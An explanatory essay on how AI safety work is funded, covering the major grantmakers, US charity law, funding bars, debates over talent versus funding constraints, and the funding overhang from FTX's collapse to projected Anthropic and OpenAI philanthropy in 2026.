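# Funding overhang and absorptive capacity as limits on fast AI safety spending

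## How AI safety work is funded

AI safety is the effort to reduce severe risks from advanced AI through research, policy, advocacy and training. AI companies and governments employ some of the people who do this work, but many of the rest work at nonprofits that depend on grants, and most of the grant money comes from a few very rich donors. Donors gave the whole field around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The charity's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaking organisation in the field. Coefficient alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

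That growth stems partly from a belief in short "AI timelines", which are estimates that AI able to transform the world will arrive within a few years. A donor who expects to wait thirty years can invest the money, watch which projects work and give later. Waiting makes much less sense for a donor who expects transformative AI in three years, because money left unspent when it arrives may no longer be useful. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) also argues that a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. However, Coefficient thinks most of its work is worth doing even if timelines turn out to be long, and it has one team that plans specifically for arrival within the next few years.

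Some donors who expect transformative AI soon now want to spend their money on AI safety before it arrives. It is unclear whether the field can use that much money well in so little time.

### From donor to salary

Money for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data and benchmarks on AI progress, may well come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who set up a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011. They decide how much to give and, broadly, to which causes. The money then sits in one of several places, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and sets no deadline for passing the money on. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* lists two charities that host such accounts for it, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National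 Philanthropic Trust.

The search for projects falls to Coefficient Giving, which grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and went by the name Open Philanthropy until 2025. It employs grantmakers, people who find, investigate and recommend grants, usually with someone else's money. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps:

1. A grantmaker talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for senior staff.
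2. If they agree, the grantmaker investigates, typically for one to three months. This takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time and covers, among other things, what the group would do with grants of different sizes.
3. The grantmaker argues the case in writing to a manager and senior leadership, who often decide within one or two weeks.

Coefficient has been speeding up its grant approvals. By September 2026 a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. In one case Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute.

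That approval is not the final legal decision. The company that employs most of Coefficient's staff generally pays no grants itself. It sends a recommendation to whichever body holds the money, which does its own legal checks and formally decides. Over 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient has conditionally approved have been paid. In 2024 the median wait at this stage ranged from 22 days for a US nonprofit to 76 days for a university abroad. The donors' veto is more serious. They can override their grantmakers, as 80,000 Hours warns people considering grantmaking jobs, and Good Ventures has in the past stopped funding some of the areas that Coefficient worked on.

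Two Coefficient grantmakers, Catherine Brewer and Luke Muehlhauser, recommended a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI. Epoch's *Support Us* page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. That is almost exactly a third of the total, so it looks like the first of three annual payments. Epoch received the money as general support, so its managers choose whom to hire and what to pay them.

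*2025 Fundraiser* (2025), from the small research nonprofit Forethought, sets out a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for about 13 staff. That is roughly $317,000 per person, including salaries, programme costs and overheads, so a million dollars pays for about three people for a year.

### The main funders

Other large funders divide up decision-making differently. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grant platform Manifund keeps up to date, profiles more than a dozen of them, and four besides Coefficient matter most here.

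Longview Philanthropy mainly advises major donors, designing their giving strategies and recommending grants, but it also runs some funds of its own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) relies on part-time recommenders to judge applications, and had twelve of them in 2026. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded its main round that year, joined for the first time by Moskovitz. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, finds most of its grants through its own research and doesn't answer most unsolicited proposals. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has a small "AI resilience" team and no application route for AI safety work.

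Manifund's estimates, as of 1 November 2026, cover only AI safety grants and the staff who work on them:

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expects to give in 2026 | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 |

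The rows add up to about $534 million for 2025 and $1.6 billion for 2026, compared with $9 million in 2017. Both sums are rough, and they can count the same dollar twice when one funder gives through another, although Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture.

Uncertainty in the individual figures is probably a bigger problem. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) listed $350 million for Longview, because its compiler had doubled half a year's growth in a running total on Longview's website. The OpenAI Foundation's figure relies on more than $130 million of grants that the Foundation said in June it was finalising but had not listed publicly by November. Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum across all its focus areas, including animal welfare. The staff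 column is also partly estimated. Coefficient's count combines 43 people on its AI teams with 32 who represent an estimated share of its operations, communications and partnerships staff.

AI safety funding has almost certainly grown. By its own narrower count, which covers technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

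### What US law allows

Most of this money passes through American legal vehicles, and the choice of vehicle affects how quickly the money must be distributed and whether it can fund political activity.

A private foundation gets its money from few sources, often a single family. Each year it must give away at least 5% of its investment assets, according to the accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies. A foundation that falls short owes a 30% tax on the shortfall, and a further 100% if it still has not distributed the money within 90 days of a notice from the IRS (*Taxes on failure to distribute income*). It also owes tax on anything it spends on lobbying, and on most spending to influence an election. It can still give general support to a public charity that does some lobbying. The law firm Adler & Colvin explains in its *Lobbying Overview for Private Foundations* that this lobbying does not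 count as the foundation's own unless the foundation earmarked the grant for it.

A public charity raises money from a wider range of sources and faces looser rules. It has no minimum payout. It may lobby, as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of what it does, but it may not take part in election campaigns. A charity that wants a clearer limit than "substantial" can choose a numerical test instead (Chung 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). It may then spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying and a falling share of the rest, up to $1 million a year. That cap is 2% of a $50 million budget.

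Donor-advised funds benefit from these looser rules because each one is an account inside a public charity. According to the IRS, the charity has legal control of the money and the donor keeps only the right to advise. In practice, the charity usually sends the money where the donor advises.

Groups that exist mainly to change the law tend to use another form, the social welfare organisation, or "501(c)(4)" after its paragraph in the tax code. It can lobby without limit and can also campaign in elections, as long as campaigning is not its main activity. However, its donors generally get no charitable deduction, so a gift for lobbying costs them more than an equal gift for research.

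None of these rules puts much pressure on a donor with short timelines. A foundation that paid out exactly 5% a year and earned nothing on its investments would still hold about 86% of its money after three years, and a donor-advised fund could still hold all of its money.

### Stock, flow and the funding bar

A funder's stock is the money it holds, its flow is the money it gives in a year, and its payout rate is the flow as a share of the stock. A funder with a large stock can have a small flow. The OpenAI Foundation controls hundreds of billions of dollars on paper but gave nothing to AI safety in 2025.

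Announced commitments can also exceed what funders have paid so far. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press coverage that Manifund cites. Some of the billion dollars that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026 will pay for work in later years. For example, its grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, covers two years.

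How much a funder gives in a year depends on what the next dollar would achieve, which can be far less than the average dollar achieves. Suppose a hypothetical funder holds $100 million and has $10 million worth of projects to choose from each year. The best $4 million of these do 10 points of good per million dollars, the next $3 million do 5 points per million, and the last $3 million do 2. Funding everything would produce 61 points, an average of 6.1 per million, and a report to the donor could truthfully quote that average. But the last million would add only 2 points, which is its marginal value.

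Suppose the funder believes that any money it saves will eventually buy 3 points per million. Its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant, is then 3 points per million. It funds the first two batches, for a total of $7 million, and turns down the third, even though those projects would do some good. Its payout rate is 7%. After three years, ignoring investment returns, it has given $21 million and still holds $79 million.

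Short timelines reduce the value of saving. If the funder comes to think there is an even chance that transformative AI will arrive before it can use its savings, each million dollars saved is worth only 1.5 points in expectation. The bar drops to 1.5, the third batch clears it, and the funder gives $10 million a year. It would still have $70 million left after three years, because the field has no other projects for it to fund.

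The bar that grants must meet in practice is harder to determine. In its global health and wellbeing work, Coefficient aims for each dollar to do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It does not apply that number to AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the record of similar grants.

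Coefficient still holds grants to a minimum return on investment (ROI). In the comments on Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a reader asked why Coefficient had left several well-regarded groups short of money they could apparently use. Muehlhauser replied that some groups could spend more in "net-positive ways, but not above our ROI bar on the current margin". Others, he wrote, were waiting to be investigated or were looking for different funders so as not to depend on Coefficient. An outsider who sees a good organisation with an unfilled budget cannot tell which of these reasons applies.

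## What "talent-constrained" and "funding-constrained" mean

How fast AI safety can use money depends partly on what the field is short of. The usual terms for these shortages come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The movement supplied much of AI safety's early funding and staff.

The EA Forum wiki entry *Constraints on effective altruism* explains the terms with two imaginary organisations, each of which has ten staff and wants to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year but has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. It is talent-constrained, and extra money would add little. Organisation B is funding-constrained. Several suitable people have written in asking for work, but it has less than $1 million, which only just covers its costs, so it can't afford to hire them.

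Most real organisations fall somewhere between A and B, so a donor needs a way to measure how close they are to each.

### A more exact definition

In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), Benjamin Todd defines a cause as short of a particular skill if adding a paid worker with that skill would achieve much more than adding money equal to the worker's salary. The same comparison works for a single organisation.

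Suppose each person costs $100,000 a year, and an organisation's output is simply the number of suitable people it employs. Then:

output = the smaller of P and M/c

Here P is the number of suitable people willing to work there, M is its annual budget and c is the annual cost per person. Organisation A has 10 suitable people and enough money for 50, so its output is 10. Give B exactly $1 million and three suitable applicants on top of its ten staff. It has 13 suitable people and enough money for 10, so its output is also 10. But the two respond very differently to help:

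| What a donor adds | Change in A's output | Change in B's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | 0 | +1 |
| One suitable person, paid from the existing budget | +1 | 0 |
| One suitable person and $100,000 | +1 | +1 |

Todd's definition compares the bottom row with the top row. For A, a paid worker adds 1 and the salary alone adds nothing, so A is talent-constrained. For B, the paid worker adds no more than the salary would. An organisation with exactly ten suitable people and exactly $1 million would gain only from getting another suitable person and another salary together.

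The dollar value of a suitable person is the extra output from that person divided by the extra output from one more dollar. One more dollar adds no output at A, so no sum of money would make up for losing a member of staff.

That is too extreme, because money and people can partly replace each other. A rich organisation can buy computing power or pay contractors, and people at a poor one can accept lower salaries. A simple formula that allows for this sets output equal to the square root of P × M/c. A's output is then about 22.4. Another $100,000 raises it by about 0.2, while another suitable person raises it by about 1.1, five times as much. Under this formula, the dollar value of a person always equals the budget divided by the number of suitable people, which is $500,000 for A and about $77,000 for B. A is still talent-constrained and B funding-constrained, but extra money now raises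 A's output.

Todd also gave a version for economists, which compares elasticities, meaning how much output rises when people or money increase by 1%. This can give a different result from the definition above. Under the square-root formula, 1% more people and 1% more money each add about 0.5% to output at both organisations, so by this measure A is no more talent-constrained than B. Comparing a worker with a salary is more useful to a donor, who has to decide what to do with a particular sum.

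### The case for talent gaps, and its correction

Todd thought effective altruists paid too much attention to money. Many of them were "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. The movement's charity evaluators looked for charities that could use donations, so the ones they found needed money.

Todd argued that AI safety funders were already struggling to find enough people to fund. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) added only $1 million because it judged that this would cover the remaining high-quality proposals. Todd knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to support safety researchers but thought there were too few. Todd thought higher salaries wouldn't help much because the skills took years to learn and few people were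 interested. The imbalance would probably grow, since Open Philanthropy might eventually give away $8 billion and Todd saw nothing that would increase the number of suitable people at a similar rate.

Todd also made a more general argument about trust. If a donor pays computer scientists who don't care about AI risk to research it, the donor can't easily tell from day to day whether they are making progress, and the scientists may struggle to guess which lines of work the donor would find most important. So the donor funds only people who already care about the problem, and runs out of those people before running out of money. Todd accepted that this applies much less to work that is easy to check, such as handing out malaria nets. By the same logic, it should apply less to AI safety projects with clear deliverables than to open-ended research.

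Three years later, 80,000 Hours decided that the phrase "talent gap" had confused people. Its November 2018 article *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* explains that fields usually lack specific skills rather than talent in general. AI safety, for example, needed machine learning researchers who could do field-defining work and understood the alignment problem, and people who could run a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff. It also needed people who could do "disentanglement research", or sorting out the basic questions in a field that has no agreed framework yet.

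A shortage of a rare combination of skills suggests that most bright, hard-working people who want to help can't fill it, even though talk of a "talent shortage" can sound like an invitation to all of them. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a notice to the top of Todd's original article, warning that it could mislead people who didn't also read the correction.

The correction also mentions a narrower definition that some organisations used. By this definition, an organisation is talent-constrained if people who could take a reasonably important job there would typically help it more by taking the job than by earning to give. 80,000 Hours objects that good candidates for chief operating officer could often earn a lot elsewhere, while good community organisers usually couldn't. An organisation that needs a community organiser would therefore count as more talent-constrained than one that needs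 a chief operating officer, even if both hires were equally valuable.

### What organisations said a hire was worth

80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017) describes an August 2016 survey of 16 organisations, an early attempt to measure the talent shortage. The next two surveys estimated the value of staff in dollars.

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017) asked leaders to think of a typical recent hire, junior or senior, and name the compensation that would have just made up for nobody being able to hire that person for another three years. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) changed the wording slightly, so that the employee would have to "stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". Between 23 and 27 people answered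 each question.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior hire, median | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Senior hire, average | $8,200,000 | $7,400,000 |
| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $500,000 to $19,000,000 | $380,000 to $20,000,000 |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, average | $1,300,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000 to $1,000,000 | $60,000 to $3,210,000 |

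The junior hires included research assistants, events organisers and web developers. A few very high answers raised the averages, and in 2017 a single outlier roughly doubled the average for senior hires.

Both samples mixed AI safety groups with charities that work on poverty or animal welfare. In 2018, however, 80,000 Hours also asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million.

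These numbers aren't obviously absurd. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much* (2019) gives the example of GiveWell, which had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to its recommended charities. That is $4 million per employee per year, so someone who improved the recommendations by even a few percent could be worth millions. But 80,000 Hours also told readers, with good reason, not to rely on the figures when making career decisions.

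Most importantly, a high answer can mean that the organisation puts a low value on money. If an organisation can raise funds whenever it wants, another $1 million changes little, so its leader will turn down that much to keep even a moderately useful employee. In principle, the leader should consider giving the money to a group that needs it, as A could with B. The question didn't prompt anyone to consider this, and 80,000 Hours suspected that many people didn't think of it.

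Keeping someone is also worth more than looking for someone new. By the time leaders answered, their organisations had already paid to find, vet and train these people, and knew that they had worked out. Searching for a new employee takes senior staff time and may fail, and even a successful hire needs managing. 80,000 Hours illustrates the effect of management time with three imaginary candidates who would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, and would each take up $100,000 worth of a manager's time. After subtracting that time, they are worth $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate is therefore worth five times as much to the organisation as the runner-up, despite producing only 36% more.

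Many leaders probably answered from instinct, within a couple of minutes. They may have exaggerated the value of their own teams, but they also had a reason to understate it, since saying that staff are worth millions implies that donors' money isn't needed.

Later questions separated some of these effects. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* covered 25 attendees at a meeting of effective altruist leaders. On average, they valued their preferred candidate for a junior job at about $89,000 more than their second choice, and at about $272,000 more than leaving the job empty. For a senior job, the figures were $455,000 and $1.45 million. These averages are far below those from 2017 and 2018, mainly because the earlier question supposed that an existing employee couldn't work for anyone for three years and didn't allow for a replacement. The typical second-choice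 junior candidate was worth about $95,000 to the organisation, which Rethink Priorities thought might be roughly the cost of hiring someone.

80,000 Hours also asked leaders in 2017 how much more good they could do over three years with twice the funding, or with twice as many applicants of the same quality. On average, they said 36% more with the funding and 48% more with the applicants. If the organisations had all been like A under the "smaller of" formula, extra money would have added nothing. The square-root formula fits much better, since it predicts a gain of about 41% from doubling either people or money, although twice as many applicants doesn't mean twice as many staff. In 2018, leaders rated their shortage of talent at 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, and their shortage of funding at 1.5. So these organisations probably did want good staff more than money, but by a much smaller margin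 than the million-dollar valuations suggest.

### Different causes lack different things

Kat Woods argued in *“EA” doesn’t have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps* (2018) that it made no sense to ask whether effective altruism as a whole was short of people or money. Woods estimated that poverty charities could use about 10 more people from the movement and $86 million. Woods thought AI safety needed about 50 people and hardly any money, because most projects were already well funded and some were turning large funders away. Woods wasn't confident in these numbers, especially the one for AI. One commenter replied that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which worked partly on AI, was short of money, so needs differed even within AI safety.

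Todd agreed that causes differ. He said the general claim was that within the causes 80,000 Hours considered most important, people could usually do more good by working directly than by earning to give.

An apparent contradiction about animal welfare also came up in the comments. Todd had written in 2015 that the field was short of money, and Woods now said that it was short of people. Both may have been right at the time. Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for farm animal welfare, said in September 2017 that groups in the area had been short of money until about two years earlier. Then Open Philanthropy and several other donors arrived, and the shortage of people became the bigger problem. A large enough donor can therefore change a field's main constraint within a couple of years, so a survey from before the money arrived is weak evidence about the situation afterwards.

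### The rejected applicants

While leaders were saying in surveys that they needed talent, their organisations were rejecting many well-qualified people. In *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), a pseudonymous applicant described applying for 20 positions in 12 months and getting none. The applicant had ranked 16th among roughly 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The applications took the equivalent of seven or eight weeks of full-time work.

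In *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger agent18 looked at individual hiring rounds and thought talent looked plentiful. Open Philanthropy wanted five researchers in 2018 and received more than 100 strong applications. It interviewed 59 people, offered trials to 17 and hired five. The Effective Altruism Foundation got 66 applications within two weeks for two jobs, and filled both.

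Rejections alone are weak evidence, though. According to 80,000 Hours, most employers accept between 1% and 10% of applicants, so an organisation that accepted three times the usual share would still turn most people away. It matters more whether the people it rejected could have done the job, and why it stopped hiring when it did.

80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) offers an answer to the second question. Most of these organisations had fewer than 30 staff and could train only a few newcomers at a time. A bad hire could undo the work of several good ones, and managers were slow to trust new people with important tasks. An organisation might therefore have only a handful of places each year, want the best person for each, and reject many others who would have been good enough.

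A commenter on that post distinguished between senior and junior jobs. Organisations would hire almost anyone who could already lead a research group or run operations, because such people need little supervision, but there were very few of them. Junior applicants were plentiful, but they needed training, and nobody could manage dozens at once. On this account, the leaders and the rejected applicants were both right because they were talking about different jobs.

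AI policy research had a similar problem. As agent18 recounts, Carrick Flynn of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote in 2017 that most of this work had to wait until disentanglement researchers had clarified the main questions, and that until then even extremely talented people would struggle to contribute directly. The field couldn't use a much larger number of capable people because it lacked a few specialists.

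### Could they just pay more?

Economists normally speak of a shortage at a given price. A reviewer of agent18's essay applied this to researchers at effective altruist organisations, noting that plenty of well-published academics in other fields earn much less than $100,000 a year and asking whether none of them would switch fields for twice their salary. The reviewer suggested that an organisation that can't afford to offer that is simply short of money. Vipul Naik had raised a similar possibility in 2014, according to the EA Forum's entry. A commenter on Woods's post thought that low pay explained much of the talent gap at animal charities.

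In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked leaders why they didn't raise salaries. Some said they would, or that they would spend more on recruitment and training. Others faced limits on what their institutions could pay, or worried about having to give existing staff the same raise. One said that qualified people "just don't really exist." Another guessed that paying 50% more would increase hiring by only about 10%.

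An extra hire can cost much more than their own salary if the organisation has to raise existing staff's pay too. Suppose ten people earn $100,000 each, and the organisation has to raise pay by 10% for everyone to attract an eleventh. The wage bill goes from $1 million to $1.21 million, so the eleventh person costs $210,000, about double the old salary, as 80,000 Hours also calculated. If attracting that person takes a 50% raise for everyone, the wage bill rises to $1.65 million and the extra hire costs $650,000.

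Whether this is worth paying depends on the funding bar. If a funder thinks the eleventh person would do as much good as $400,000 saved for later grants, it should pay $210,000 but not $650,000. In the second case, the organisation is talent-constrained in a sense that the economists' objection doesn't rule out. Money could buy another suitable person, but only for more than the funder thinks that person is worth.

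Short timelines can change the answer, because they make savings less valuable. If they halve the value of each saved dollar, the same person is worth $800,000 in savings, and even the expensive hire makes sense. But a scientist who needs three years to retrain won't be much help to a donor who expects transformative AI in three years, whatever the salary.

Higher pay may also attract people who care more about the salary than the problem, which raises Todd's worry about trust again. That is a good reason for caution about raising pay for open-ended research, but a weaker reason to underpay accountants or engineers, whose work is easier to judge.

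### When managers are the bottleneck

In 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism asked 33 leaders and senior staff what held their organisations back besides talent and funding. They mentioned a lack of capacity to manage and train new people far more often than anything else. One said their organisation could hire more researchers if it could supervise them better.

A shortage of managers can be mistaken for a shortage of money or researchers. An organisation with two managers who can each supervise five researchers can employ only ten, even if it has 15 suitable candidates and enough money for 20 salaries. The five candidates it rejects may well conclude that it has run out of money. Its leader, who has money to spare and too few people doing the work, may tell a survey that it is talent-constrained. A third manager would let it employ all 15 candidates, while funding another salary or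 finding another candidate would not help.

In Todd's terms, this is still a shortage of a specific skill. Money can help relieve it by paying for management training or experienced outside hires, but this takes time because a new manager has to learn the work and earn the staff's trust before supervising anyone well.

### How to tell which constraint binds

A donor can find out what an organisation lacks by changing one thing at a time. This works best for a particular job and period, such as the next 12 months, because the answer may differ for senior and junior staff.

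1. Would the organisation fill the job if it had one more salary and no new applicants? If so, it is short of money. A convincing answer includes the name of someone it would hire.
2. If not, would it fill the job if a suitable person turned up and accepted the current salary, with no new money? If so, it is short of that skill at that salary.
3. In that case, what would it cost to attract someone suitable, including raises for existing staff? If the total is below what the funder thinks the person is worth, more money would solve the problem after all.
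4. If neither money nor a person would help alone, would the two together? If so, the organisation needs both. If not, it probably lacks managers or a clear plan, or it is already the size it wants to be.

The organisations that agent18 looked at were short of different things. The Life You Can Save, a charity that promotes effective giving, was short of money. According to Jon Behar, a staff member, it had found people it wanted to add but couldn't afford them. The Future of Humanity Institute was short of people skilled in disentanglement research, and would have taken almost anyone who was good enough at it. Open Philanthropy had billions of dollars behind it and many good applicants in 2018, but by its own account it lacked the capacity to put them all to work.

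## The funding overhang, 2015 to 2026

A funding overhang is money that donors have committed to a cause beyond what they can now spend on projects that meet their standard. Its size depends on how long the donors think they have. As a rough formula:

overhang = S − T × A

S is the committed money, T is the number of years it will still be useful, and A is the amount that projects above the funding bar could use each year. The hypothetical funder described earlier has $100 million, and projects above its bar could use $7 million a year. Over 30 years, those projects could use $210 million, so the funder would run out of money long before it ran out of projects. Over three years, they could use only $21 million, which leaves an overhang of $79 million. Short timelines can therefore create an overhang even if the amount of committed money stays the same.

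A funder's unspent money is an overhang only if there are too few good projects, now and in the future, to use it. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) increased its grants from about $30 million a year in 2014–15 to between $200 million and $300 million a year by 2017, then chose to hold them steady for several years while it reviewed its progress and hired staff. An outsider who looked only at its payout rate couldn't tell whether it lacked good projects or was leaving them unfunded.

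Most estimates of the overhang count pledges, even though the donor still owns the money and may change their mind.

### Todd's estimate in 2021

In 2015, Benjamin Todd predicted that effective altruism's money would grow faster than the number of people able to use it. He checked the prediction in a 2021 article for 80,000 Hours, using figures he called extremely rough and mostly produced from memory. They cover the whole movement, including its work on poverty and animals.

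Todd put the committed money at about $46 billion, up from about $10 billion in 2015, or growth of 37% a year. About $39 billion of it belonged to Good Ventures and the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange led by Sam Bankman-Fried. Todd estimated that Dustin Moskovitz's fortune had grown to about $21 billion, which leaves roughly $18 billion for the founders of FTX, which hadn't existed in 2015.

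Donors were giving away about $420 million a year, or 0.9% of the total, and their giving had grown by only 21% a year. Leaders of the movement had said at a 2020 meeting that about 3% would be right. Todd counted about 7,400 active members, and thought their number had grown by 10% to 20% a year between 2018 and 2020.

He illustrated the result with what he called "semi-made-up numbers". They suppose that donors want to employ 30% of the members at $100,000 each, and that a fortune can pay out 2% a year forever:

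| | 2015 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30% of them | $75 million | $225 million |
| Income from the money | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Overhang per year | $125 million | $775 million |

The surplus depends on the assumed cost per staff member. At Forethought's figure of about $317,000, the 2021 payroll would be $713 million and the surplus only $287 million. The assumption that the money should last forever matters even more. Donors who wanted to spend $50 billion in three years would need to find uses for almost $17 billion a year, and the payroll would be a small fraction of that at either cost per person.

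Todd also compared the money with the value of the members' future work. He guessed that a typical member had 20 working years left and produced between $50,000 and $500,000 of value a year. That comes to between $7.4 billion and $74 billion for all members, with a central guess of $20 billion. He noted that people's skills are normally worth more than physical capital in the wider economy, but in effective altruism the money was probably worth more than the members' future work.

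Todd inferred from this that the movement was short of people who could put large sums to use: researchers who could think up big projects, founders and managers who could run them, and grantmakers who could judge them. He would usually rather find one more such person than a donor giving $3 million a year, and often rather than one giving $10 million. He thought earning to give had become less valuable by comparison, but that medium-sized donors could still help by making grants too small to be worth Open Philanthropy's time.

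He limited the claim to work on the long-term future, which includes AI safety, and to building the movement. It was less clear that global health had an overhang. He also accepted that unspent money wasn't wasted, since donors could invest it or hire people from outside the movement. But he expected the overhang to last at least five more years.

### The FTX collapse and the shortage that followed

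In July 2021, Todd warned that FTX "could easily fall 80% in a market crash". FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its founders' share of the overhang disappeared. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* recounts that when FTX collapsed, nonprofits were relying on grants that the FTX Foundation's Future Fund had promised, and some faced clawbacks of money they had already received. Some people had left their jobs to start projects that now had no funder. They applied to the remaining funders, who raised their standards and turned down work they might have supported a few months earlier.

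Todd's formula would not have predicted a shortage. Subtracting $18 billion from his $50 billion leaves $32 billion, enough to pay out $640 million a year, which is still $415 million more than his payroll figure. On his assumptions, the surplus would disappear only if the committed money fell below about $11 billion.

The formula fails here because it treats all the money as a single pool. A group that lost its FTX grant couldn't draw on Moskovitz's savings unless he and his grantmakers wanted to fund it. FTX's founders were also new donors about to increase their giving, while Good Ventures gave away a small share of its wealth each year. Losing an eager donor can hurt grantees much more than that donor's share of the total wealth suggests.

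Good Ventures then also withdrew from some areas. By early 2025 Todd, who had argued for a decade that the movement was short of people, was pointing donors to good AI safety work that Good Ventures no longer funded.

Some organisations were short of money, but Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, was struggling to spend what it had. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical AI safety there, said that a lack of grantmaking staff had held back its work in that area over the previous year or two. But when the team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

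### Ransohoff's $37 billion

In 2021, Todd thought that doubling the committed money from $60 billion to $120 billion might require winning over one person as rich as Jeff Bezos, or around ten ordinary billionaires. By 2026, the staff and shareholders of two AI companies had pledged several times as much to charity, although not specifically to effective altruist causes.

Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, added it up in May 2026. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, counted three sources:

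| Source | Calculation | Assets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion | $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | Scaled up from an estimate at a lower valuation | $60 billion |

The total is $370 billion. Ransohoff assumed the owners would want to give away 10% a year, or $37 billion across all causes. She thought 10% was conservative, since foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. If valuations doubled and the donors aimed for 15%, annual giving would be about $111 billion, which she rounded down to $100 billion.

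The employee figure also looks conservative. It is based on an estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion from when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling that estimate up in proportion with Anthropic's valuation gives $51 billion to $103 billion.

The largest figure, the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake, is less certain. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, put it at about $130 billion. The foundation's 26% stake is worth that much only if OpenAI is worth $500 billion, so the figure probably reflects an older valuation.

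Americans give roughly $600 billion a year to charity, so $37 billion would raise the national total by about 6%, and it is 23 times what the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. Ransohoff specified that the $37 billion was intended spending. She thought American charities could easily absorb another $50 billion a year, but doubted that these donors would find $50 billion worth of projects they liked.

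### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic sold its first public shares on 18 November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains what this means for charity. The table below shows the value of each source of money at the offer price, based on share counts and estimates from Canelakes and other reporters.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | When it can start to move |
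| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Partly around May 2027, fully by November 2027 |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $66 billion | By mid-May 2027 for most |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable |

The total is about $249 billion, compared with the $150 billion that Ransohoff counted for Anthropic. Much of the increase comes from the Public Benefit Fund, which didn't exist in May. Ransohoff overestimated the founders' stake at 13% of the company. They hold about 1.69 billion shares, or about 10%, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The rise in the share price more than made up for the difference.

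Donation matching explains why the employees' share is so large. Under the most generous terms, Anthropic adds $3 million for every $1 million of stock an employee pledges, while newer employees get a one-for-one match. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged $23 billion and would draw $53 billion in matches, at a price of about $95 a share. The match therefore averages 2.3 to one, so about two thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate. Roughly half of the company's staff take part.

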